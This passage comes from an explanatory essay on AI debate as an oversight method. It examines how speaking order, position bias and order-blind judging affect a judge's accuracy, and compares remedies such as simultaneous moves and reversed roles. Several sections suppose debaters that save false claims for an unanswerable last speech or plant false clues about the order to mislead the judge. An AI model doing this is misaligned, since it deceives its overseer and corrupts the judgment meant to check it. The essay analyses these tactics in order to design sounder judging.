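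This could get worse as Bob learns. If he starts saving false claims for the end, perhaps only 10% of his unanswerable claims will be true. An order-blind judge who notices that unanswered claims have become less reliable will start treating each one as only 50% likely to be true. Alice's early claims are still 90% likely to be true, but now earn her only 0.5. A judge who knows the order can distrust Bob's last speech without distrusting Alice.

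### When a judge is better off not knowing

If the debaters' arguments stay the same, a judge who uses the order correctly can't do worse by knowing it, since the judge could always ignore it. But a judge may use it badly. Suppose a judge who treats the last word as decisive accepts every claim that the opponent had no chance to answer and rejects any earlier claim that sounds suspicious. This judge would be right about only 119 of the 200 claims in the table (59.5%), and hiding the order would raise that to 70%.

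A judge like this could partly explain the second debater's success in the sequential debates that Carro and colleagues ran in 2025, but so could the way openers chose their positions. A designer can check by having the judge decide the same sequential debates, on questions with known answers, with and without a reminder of which claims the opponent could have answered. If the reminder makes the judge less accurate, the judge will probably do better without knowing the order.

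A warning may not be enough to prevent the misuse. After people had given their verdicts, Liu and colleagues asked them which side had argued in a biased way. Those who correctly named the side that used the rhetorical trick had ruled for that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Noticing a trick may protect people from it, but people may also have called a side biased because they had already rejected it. Being familiar with the particular trick made no difference.

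The debaters may also change what they say when they know how the judge will treat the order. A judge who commits to a rule in advance still can't lose by knowing the order, because the rule could ignore it, but a judge who decides case by case could end up worse off. For example, Bob might stop using his last speech to correct Alice's mistakes if he expects the judge to discount everything in it.

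Hiding the order from the judge is easiest to justify in a simultaneous round, where neither debater can answer the other and the judge loses nothing by not knowing whose text came first. The judge should still know which round each argument belongs to, since Bob can answer Alice's round-1 claims in round 2. The judge should also know that nobody could answer the closing statements, which applies equally to both sides in a simultaneous debate. In a sequential debate, only the final speech gets no chance of a reply, so pointing it out to the judge reveals who spoke last.

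### Clues in the text

In a sequential debate, the replies tend to reveal the order of the arguments. They also stop making sense if the arguments are swapped, so Carro and colleagues had only 12 verdicts on each sequential question in 2025, compared with 24 on each simultaneous one.

The holiday debate shows how hard these clues are to remove. Suppose Bob replies to Alice, "Alice is right that Bali requires a passport, but expedited service takes only two weeks." A model could rewrite this as "An expedited passport takes two weeks." This no longer mentions Alice or admits that she was right. But the judge may still wonder why someone arguing for Bali would bring up passports and guess that Alice did so first, and the only way to remove that clue is to remove the rebuttal.

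Even a partial rewrite removes some useful information. In his original reply, Bob settles that Bali requires a passport and makes clear which objection he is answering. After the rewrite, the judge has to match objections to claims without help, which is part of the work the debaters were supposed to do. The model doing the rewriting can also accidentally make one side's argument clearer or weaker.

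Khan and colleagues' results suggest that removing clues to the order may do little harm when a judge can settle the question from evidence, and much more when the judge needs to see a flaw in somebody's reasoning. In 26% of the debates that human judges got wrong, the debater with the correct answer hadn't responded adequately to the opponent. A wrong verdict could have several causes, but direct replies seem to matter to human judges. The AI judges, however, were more accurate when debaters could only quote the story than when they could also argue about it, and a list of quotations reveals little about who wrote first.

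The judge will usually still learn something about the order. Suppose the judge of the 90% and 50% claims can guess the order correctly 80% of the time. A claim that the opponent seems to have had no chance to answer is then 58% likely to be true, and one that the opponent seems to have let stand is 82% likely. The judge has recovered more than half of the hidden information and could also misuse it.

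Debaters could also plant false clues about the order, which wouldn't fool a judge who knows it. Bob, speaking last, could write his new claim as if it were an opening argument, so that the judge thinks Alice had a chance to answer it. Alice could open by rebutting something she expects Bob to say, to look like the second speaker.

### Comparing the remedies

Irving and colleagues listed three remedies in case turn order gave one debater an advantage. The debaters could move simultaneously, they could hold two debates and reverse the speaking order in the second, or the disadvantaged side could receive extra points, as White does in Go. The table compares these remedies with swapped presentation and order-blind judging. Its three middle columns show how each method affects the gain from committing first, the gain from an unanswered last word, and position bias.

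| Remedy | Committing first | Unanswered last word | Position bias | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Simultaneous moves** | Removed within each round | Both sides have one | Remains | Fewer replies, and possibly harder training |
| **Two debates with roles reversed** | Each side has it once | Each side has it once | Each side benefits once | Twice as much to write and judge |
| **Extra points** | Offset on average | Offset on average | Offset on average | Needs a graded score and a reliable estimate of the advantage |
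| **Swapped presentation** | Remains | Remains | Balanced | Twice as many verdicts, and texts that make sense in either order |
| **Order-blind judge** | Remains | Remains, and may grow | Remains | The judge can't tell which claims the opponent could have answered |

Simultaneous moves are the only remedy that stops a debater from adapting to the opponent's current argument. Irving and colleagues warned that the resulting game "may be noisier or harder to learn", because good play may require debaters to randomise. Both debaters also end with a statement the other can't answer, which is fair but leaves the judge with two untested claims instead of one.

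Reversing the roles is also fair, but it may not tell the judge much, because if the last speaker always wins, every pair of debates ends in a tie. Irving and colleagues proposed having one judge read both debates and decide who did better overall. This is more work than giving the debates to separate judges, but it can expose a dishonest closing speech. Suppose Bob ends the first debate by saying that the airline will move the flight for free, then leaves this out of the second debate, where Alice could answer it. A judge who has read both debates has good reason to doubt the claim.

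Extra points require the judge to give a score, not just name a winner. Irving and colleagues suggested that noisy yes-or-no verdicts could serve as scores, and a designer could average several verdicts on the same debate. Suppose that when debaters are equally strong, the first speaker averages 0.44 and the second averages 0.56. Adding 0.06 to the first speaker's score and subtracting 0.06 from the second's makes the averages equal.

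But no single correction for argument order will suit every debate. In Kovařík and Carey's model, arguing last can decide the result when each debater has one turn and make no difference when each has two. The right correction may also change as the debaters learn, or when a new prompt layout reverses the judge's position bias.

Extra points may have no effect in training. If Alice's reward is the judge's score, adding a constant 0.06 doesn't change which of her arguments earns the most. The points affect her choices only if a cut-off turns the score into a win or a loss, as in Go. She might then win with a modest but safe argument that would otherwise have narrowly missed the cut-off.

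Swapping the order in which the judge sees the arguments deals only with position bias. Combining it with simultaneous moves, as in Khan and colleagues' debates, addresses all three effects. Adding rounds can restore some of the replies lost when debaters move simultaneously.

Order-blind judging doesn't remove any of the three effects by itself. It mainly helps stop a judge from giving too much weight to the last argument, and it can only do that if the text doesn't reveal the order.

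When a critic has to read a solution before attacking it, simultaneous moves and swapped presentation don't work well, and adding a rebuttal only gives the solver the last word instead. If both debaters can solve problems, they can take turns as solver and critic. Otherwise, it is probably best to tell the judge which claims the other side had a chance to answer, if tests on problems with known solutions first show that this makes the judge more accurate.
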